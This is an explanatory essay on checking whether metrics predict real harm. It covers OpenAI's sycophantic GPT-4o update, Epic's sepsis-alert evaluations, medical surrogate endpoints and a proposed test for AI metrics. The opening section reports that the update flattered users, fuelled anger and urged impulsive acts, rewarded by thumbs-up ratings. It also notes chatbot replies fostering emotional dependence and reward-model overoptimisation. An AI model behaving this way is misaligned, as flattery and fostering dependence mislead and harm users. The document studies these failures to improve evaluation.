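On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

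Most of the test results before the release had looked good. OpenAI ran its standard questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Its safety tests mostly covered malicious users and sensitive topics such as suicide. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems.

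Some expert testers who talked to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good results from users, and it released the update.

The users' reactions were a poor check because the update had partly trained the model on the same kind of reaction, using a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, although each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. A model that learns to please people will probably also please the people in a trial, so sycophancy could improve the trial's result. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's first explanation, which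 was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Two days of ordinary use showed that something was wrong. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also added tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned an early trial for volunteers. It committed to blocking a release over problems with deception, personality or other behaviour, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the trial with users looks good.

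The episode shows that good scores and satisfied users can accompany a serious fault that none of the tests was designed to measure. The company's account of its own mistake omits how often testers had felt that something was off before releases that turned out fine, so we can't use it to judge how reliable testers' impressions are. The account also gives no scores, number of affected conversations or estimate of harm.

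New tests help with the known fault, but related problems are still hard to forecast. In the GPT-5.4 study, replies that encouraged users to depend emotionally on the chatbot were three times as common as the simulation had predicted.

### Sepsis warnings in hospitals

Hospitals have been checking AI systems against records for longer. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes medical record software for more than half of US hospitals, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

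Evaluators usually score such a model by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) found 0.63 in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. About one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

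The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that wasn't clinically meaningful.

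The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients, in which the AUC depended heavily on when the scores were made. It was 0.87 over the whole hospital stay, 0.62 for scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 for scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, when a warning would have been most useful. The researchers suspected that the model was picking up signs in the records that a doctor already feared sepsis.

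In 2022 Epic released a second version of its model, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients, so those results no longer describe its current product. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version in 227,091 visits to four hospital systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same hospital systems. The new version's AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the team counted only scores from before any sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. Epic's own figures for this version, 0.83 to 0.86, were about right.

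The second version was better at every hospital system, so the AUC is a good guide to which version to use. It is a much poorer guide to whether a single alert is correct. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 in one system to 37 in another, so a hospital cannot safely copy the threshold used elsewhere.

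The AUC also leaves out some patients. The second version is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases the model caught there from 60 to 42 per cent.

Two other evaluations of the second version show how much the result depends on what the evaluator counts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) covers 31,951 stays in the Tufts hospitals near Boston. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) covers 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals.

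| Hospitals | What the evaluators counted | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tufts | The highest score for each patient | 0.86 |
| Tufts | Scores throughout the stay, hour by hour | 0.62 |
| Tufts | The same, with alerts muted for eight hours after each alert | 0.53 |
| Mass General Brigham | Sepsis as defined for Medicare's quality reports | 0.94 |
| Mass General Brigham | Sepsis as defined for most clinical research | 0.89 |
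| Mass General Brigham | Sepsis as defined for national disease surveillance | 0.85 |

Tuttle and colleagues argue that using only each patient's highest score makes the model look more accurate than it is. Patients without sepsis typically left after 4.7 hours, while those with sepsis stayed for 6.8 days, so the first group had little time to set off false alerts. Staff also respond to alerts as they arrive, not to a patient's highest score. Counting hour by hour gave 24 false alerts for each true one, compared with six when each patient counted once.

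The hour-by-hour figure of 0.62 is probably unusually low, because Tufts had not adjusted the model to its own patients. Wong and colleagues, whose hospitals had adjusted it, found 0.75 to 0.85 for individual scores over the following 12 hours. They also used a different averaging method, so the adjustment may not explain the whole difference.

Hospital records also omit sepsis cases that clinicians missed. Under the definition that Wong and colleagues used, a patient counts as having sepsis only if a clinician ordered cultures and gave antibiotics. If everyone missed the sepsis, the patient counts as healthy. Suppose the records contain 100 patients with sepsis and the model flagged 60 of them. If clinicians missed another 25 cases and the model flagged five of those, it caught 65 of 125, or 52 per cent, rather than the 60 per cent calculated from the records.

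The alerts can also change the records. A doctor who responds to a false alert may order cultures and antibiotics, which makes the patient more likely to meet the definition of sepsis and the alert more likely to count as correct. Wong and colleagues think this effect was limited, because recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same and the hospitals were already using alerts from the first version. Tufts and Mass General Brigham avoided the problem by hiding the scores from staff during their studies.

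None of these studies measured whether the alerts saved lives. Better evidence was slow to change practice. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

### Harm that leaves no record

The Michigan researchers could check Epic's claims because their hospital had both the model's scores and the patients' later records. A chatbot company can see from a conversation that its model encouraged someone to act on impulse, but it seldom knows whether the person then left a job or stopped taking a medicine. Users may never report the harm, or may not connect it with the chatbot.

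Some of this information reaches the public through news reports. The *New York Times* reported on people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling", and the article prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy. Reporters can find out what happened after a conversation ended, but a collection of such stories cannot show how common the harm is.

Even the set of conversations is incomplete. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, business customers, conversations with attached files, people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and software that other companies had built on those models. People who want to hide their activity may be more likely to use temporary chats, in which case the measured rates would understate some kinds of misuse.

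Deployment records also lack the control group that a randomised trial provides. If 50 users in a million come to harm after asking a chatbot for medical advice, the records alone cannot show whether the chatbot caused the harm, or whether more users would have come to harm without it.

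## How medicine tests a substitute measure before relying on it

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress these beats, and doctors can see the effect on a heart recording without waiting to count deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs also saved lives. It randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo after a drug had suppressed their extra beats. The table shows deaths over an average of ten months for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide.

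| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3 per cent on the drugs and 3.5 per cent on placebo. The drugs raised deaths from arrhythmia, which they were supposed to prevent, and the researchers stopped using both drugs. The extra beats had responded well in every patient who entered the trial, so measuring them more precisely would not have revealed the danger.

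Suppression of the extra beats was a surrogate endpoint, a quickly measured result used in place of the outcome patients care about. Statisticians have since developed formal ways to test whether a surrogate is a valid substitute.

### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measure is a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatment changes it is also a valid test of whether the treatment changes the true outcome. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, list four conditions for checking this:

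1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the true outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
4. Among patients with the same surrogate result, the treatment makes no further difference to the true outcome.

Extra heartbeats meet the third condition but not the fourth. If the drugs had affected survival only through the extra beats, suppressing the beats would have reduced deaths.

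The fourth condition is hard to meet even in theory. Prentice considered using a diagnosis of "advanced" breast cancer as a surrogate for death from breast cancer in screening trials. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without the diagnosis have almost no risk of dying of the disease, but narrow enough that women with the diagnosis face the same risk whether or not they were screened. Broadening the definition makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder.

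Proving the condition from data is harder still, because it requires that an effect be absent, and a trial that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one. The second condition requires showing that a treatment changes the true outcome, and researchers who have already shown this no longer need a surrogate.

Buyse and colleagues ran into these difficulties with two large trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, where the surrogate was the time until the cancer progressed and the outcome was survival. The treatment's effect on survival just missed statistical significance (p = 0.079), so the second condition failed. They also calculated the share of the survival effect that the surrogate explained. A perfect surrogate would explain 100 per cent, but the result was 134 per cent because the estimated effect changed direction once they adjusted for progression.

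Even a surrogate that meets the criteria is valid only for the treatments being compared. Prentice suggested that blood pressure might stand in for heart disease when researchers compare blood pressure drugs, but probably not when they compare cholesterol drugs.

### Patients and trials

Buyse and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail criteria with two measurements. The first is how strongly the surrogate is associated with the outcome among patients, after adjusting for treatment. For the second, researchers calculate the treatment's average effects on the surrogate and the outcome in each of several trials. They then calculate R², the share of the variation in the outcome effects that the surrogate effects explain.

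An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that frail, average and fit patients on the standard treatment have tumours that shrink by 10, 20 and 30 per cent, and live for 10, 20 and 30 months. Researchers test four new drugs against the standard treatment, one in each trial, and each drug adds the same amount for every patient:

| Drug | Extra shrinkage (percentage points) | Extra survival (months) |
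| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 4 |
| C | 15 | 0 |
| D | 15 | 4 |

Among patients on the same treatment, the correlation between shrinkage and survival is 1, because fitter patients do better on both. Across the four trials, the correlation is zero. So a doctor could use shrinkage to predict how long a patient will live, but a regulator could not use it to choose the best drug.

FRE can have the opposite pattern, since it can help a hospital compare navigation systems but reveals little about which registration went wrong.

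*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) compares two surrogate measures in breast cancer, one that failed and one that held up. The one that failed was the complete disappearance of the tumour after drugs given before surgery. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those whose tumours disappeared had relapses and other serious events at less than half the rate of the rest (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But across the trials, a drug's effect on tumour disappearance did not reliably predict its effect on those events (R² of 0.03, 95% interval 0 to 0.25).

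Disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, proved a good surrogate for overall survival in HER2-positive breast cancer. In eight trials of treatment after surgery, with 21,480 patients, its correlation with overall survival was 0.90 among individual patients. Across trials, R² was 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) with one outlying trial excluded. Part of this agreement is automatic, since a death without a relapse counts in both measures. The surrogate still saves years of waiting, because a fifth of patients relapse or die within about six years, but it takes about 13 years for a fifth to die.

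Disease-free survival would still fall short of a strict German standard. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* reports that Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care considers a surrogate highly reliable if the 95 per cent interval for the correlation across trials lies entirely at or above 0.85, and invalid if it lies entirely at or below 0.70. The square roots of the R² figures give a lower limit of about 0.82 for disease-free survival, which puts it in the uncertain range. Tumour disappearance is invalid because its upper limit is 0.5.

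A surrogate can also stop working as medicine changes. In advanced bowel cancer, a treatment's effect on the time to progression or death once predicted its effect on survival almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98 across ten trials. A later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46. A likely reason is that more patients now get effective treatment after their cancer progresses, so progression no longer determines how long they live.

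### The surrogate paradox

The arrhythmia drugs are a standard example of the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. According to *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, passing the usual statistical tests of a surrogate does not fully rule this out.

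*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* recommends three questions that VanderWeele proposed for judging the danger. Could the treatment do harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate, such as a toxic side effect? Could a third factor, such as the patients' fitness in the invented example, explain why the surrogate and the outcome are correlated? Could the treatment improve the surrogate in people other than those whose outcome the surrogate affects?

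To illustrate the last and least obvious possibility, suppose 100 patients have the same number of extra heartbeats, which are harmless in 90 of them and dangerous in the other ten. A drug that halves the extra beats in the 90 and doubles them in the ten lowers the total by 35 per cent but raises the risk of death.

Acting on a surrogate can also make a good one look useless. Buyse and colleagues describe doctors who give patients stronger treatment after surgery if their tumours have not disappeared. If the stronger treatment works, a drug that clears fewer tumours may have the same survival rate as a better one.

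### What regulators accept

Drug regulators often accept surrogates on weaker evidence than this. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* sets out two legal grades of surrogate. A surrogate "known to predict" benefit can support ordinary approval, as LDL cholesterol does for cholesterol-lowering drugs. One "reasonably likely" to predict benefit can support accelerated approval, as the reduction of amyloid plaques does in Alzheimer's disease. The FDA decides case by case whether to accept a surrogate, based partly on how the drug works, and stops accepting one for accelerated approval if later trials fail to show the expected benefit.

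Companies that receive accelerated approval must run those later trials. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reports that half of the accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2021 became full approvals, in a median of 3.2 years. In 2022, federal inspectors found that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished trials were behind schedule. Congress then gave the FDA the power to require that the trials be under way at the time of approval.

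Many of the surrogates in the FDA's table have no published test across trials. *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024) examined 37 of them and found no suitable meta-analysis for 22. Those 22 may still predict clinical outcomes. Joshua Wallach, who led the study, wants the FDA to summarise the evidence for each surrogate or state that none exists (Jordan, 2024, *Analysis Suggests Additional Evidence Necessary for Surrogate Markers Used as Endpoints*). Publishers of AI benchmarks could do the same for each benchmark.

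US regulators increasingly approve cancer treatments on the basis of substitute measures rather than survival. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports on a study of 385 US oncology approvals. Overall survival was the main endpoint for 40 per cent of them in 2006–2010 and 18.7 per cent in 2021–2025. The share based on response rate, which counts patients whose tumours respond to treatment, rose from 10 to 42.6 per cent, although response rate correlates less strongly with survival than time to progression does. Most of the recent approvals based on substitute measures were regular approvals, which carry no obligation to confirm the benefit afterwards.

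### A test for an AI metric

The medical methods suggest a four-step test: name the harm, measure both the harm and the metric on the same systems, check whether changing a system's score on the metric changes the harm, and repeat the check after developers have optimised for the metric.

The harm should be an event that somebody can count without using the metric, such as a chatbot user with a medical emergency staying at home, rather than "unsafe output". Hospitals record deaths and delayed treatment, and trials can record what people decide to do, but chatbot companies mostly have conversations, which do not show what happened next. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) similarly distinguishes assumptions about the task, which a better benchmark can address, from assumptions about outcomes, which require data from real use. Users' approval cannot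 replace such data, since the people who tried OpenAI's sycophantic update seemed to like it.

For the second step, researchers already have paired measurements for simulated driving, reward models and hospital sepsis alerts. OpenAI has them for misbehaviour in its own traffic, and outsiders can approximate part of that traffic with WildChat. The strongest of the correlations across models is 0.87, between reward models' benchmark scores and their best-of-N results. Its 95 per cent interval is about 0.82 to 0.91, so it too would narrowly miss the German standard.

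A correlation across models can also be confounded in the same way as a correlation across patients. More capable models may do better on both the metric and the outcome, just as fitter patients do, even if improving the metric would not improve the outcome. Confounding can also make a useful metric look useless. If a company adds safeguards to every model that scores badly, those models may cause no more harm than the others.

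The third step avoids these problems by studying changes. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies the meta-analytic method to AI products, treating each change to a product, such as a new prompt or model, as a trial. A company tests the old and new versions offline, then gives them to randomly chosen groups of users in an A/B test. After many changes, it can check whether improvements in the offline score predict improvements for users. Schultzberg proves that a score can predict these improvements without capturing everything a change does to individual users, and that capturing all of those effects doesn't guarantee that it will predict them.

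Companies that run A/B tests hold the necessary data but rarely publish them. Schultzberg used a public archive of headline experiments from the website Upworthy. An AI judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. Across 183 headline changes, R² was 0.023. This low value is unsurprising, since a headline can attract clicks by withholding information, and it shows little about how better-matched metrics would perform.

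The study of bias in word embeddings comes closer to a test of harm, because its researchers deliberately altered the embeddings. The bias score and unequal treatment in hate speech detection moved together under some alterations and in opposite directions under others. As Prentice said of drugs, a surrogate may be valid for one kind of intervention and not for another.

Mixing kinds of change can create a correlation that is absent within each kind. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the score does not predict the outcome within either of two kinds of change, but one kind raises both the score and the outcome on average and the other lowers both. Pooling them gives an R² of 0.81, much as Fitzpatrick's overlaid plots made FRE appear to predict TRE. Schultzberg calls the usual comparison of benchmark scores across very different models the extreme case of this mistake.

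Random measurement error, by contrast, makes a substitute measure look less predictive than it is. In another example, a true R² of 0.6 appears as 0.24 because both the offline test and the A/B test are noisy. A company can correct for this if it knows how noisy they are. A biased judge is more dangerous. Suppose an AI judge correctly marks 90 per cent of the old version's good answers as good but only 87 per cent of the new version's, perhaps because it is biased against the new style. A real improvement of 2 percentage points can then look like a decline of 0.25 points, and adding test items only makes the wrong estimate more precise. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) also treats AI judges' scores as surrogates that need calibration.

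Even a fairly good surrogate replaces few trials. Assuming a true R² of 0.6 and other plausible figures, Schultzberg calculates that a company willing to accept a 10 per cent risk of error could release 14 per cent of changes and reject 6 per cent on the offline score alone, but would still need an A/B test for the other 80 per cent. Establishing the relation would also require data from many changes. If the true correlation were 0.92, a company would need about 38 changes, measured without error, before the lower end of the confidence interval exceeded the German limit of 0.85.

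Schultzberg's outcomes are things like engagement, revenue and solved support requests. Severe harms are much rarer. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from one case in 100,000 users to two, a company would need about 2.4 million users in each group. The largest chatbots have enough users for that, and their developers could randomise who gets a new model first. Finding out who came to harm would be harder. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of refusal rates or attack success rates with harm to people across a series of changes.

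The fourth step is necessary because a metric can fail once developers use it to train or select models. The best data come from experiments on reward models, where training against the reward model's score raised true quality at first and then lowered it. Developers can keep some measures out of training, as engineers keep some markers out of a registration, but those measures are still proxies and need the same test.

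Relying on a metric also cuts off the data needed to check it. If a company releases every high-scoring change without an A/B test, it never learns whether high scores have stopped predicting good outcomes. Schultzberg proposes testing a random sample of those changes anyway. A small sample can easily miss the bad changes. Suppose a company releases 50 changes a year on their scores alone, and each has a one in ten chance of making things worse. If it tests five of them, there is a 59 per cent chance that none of the five is bad. If it tests 25, the chance is about 7 per cent.
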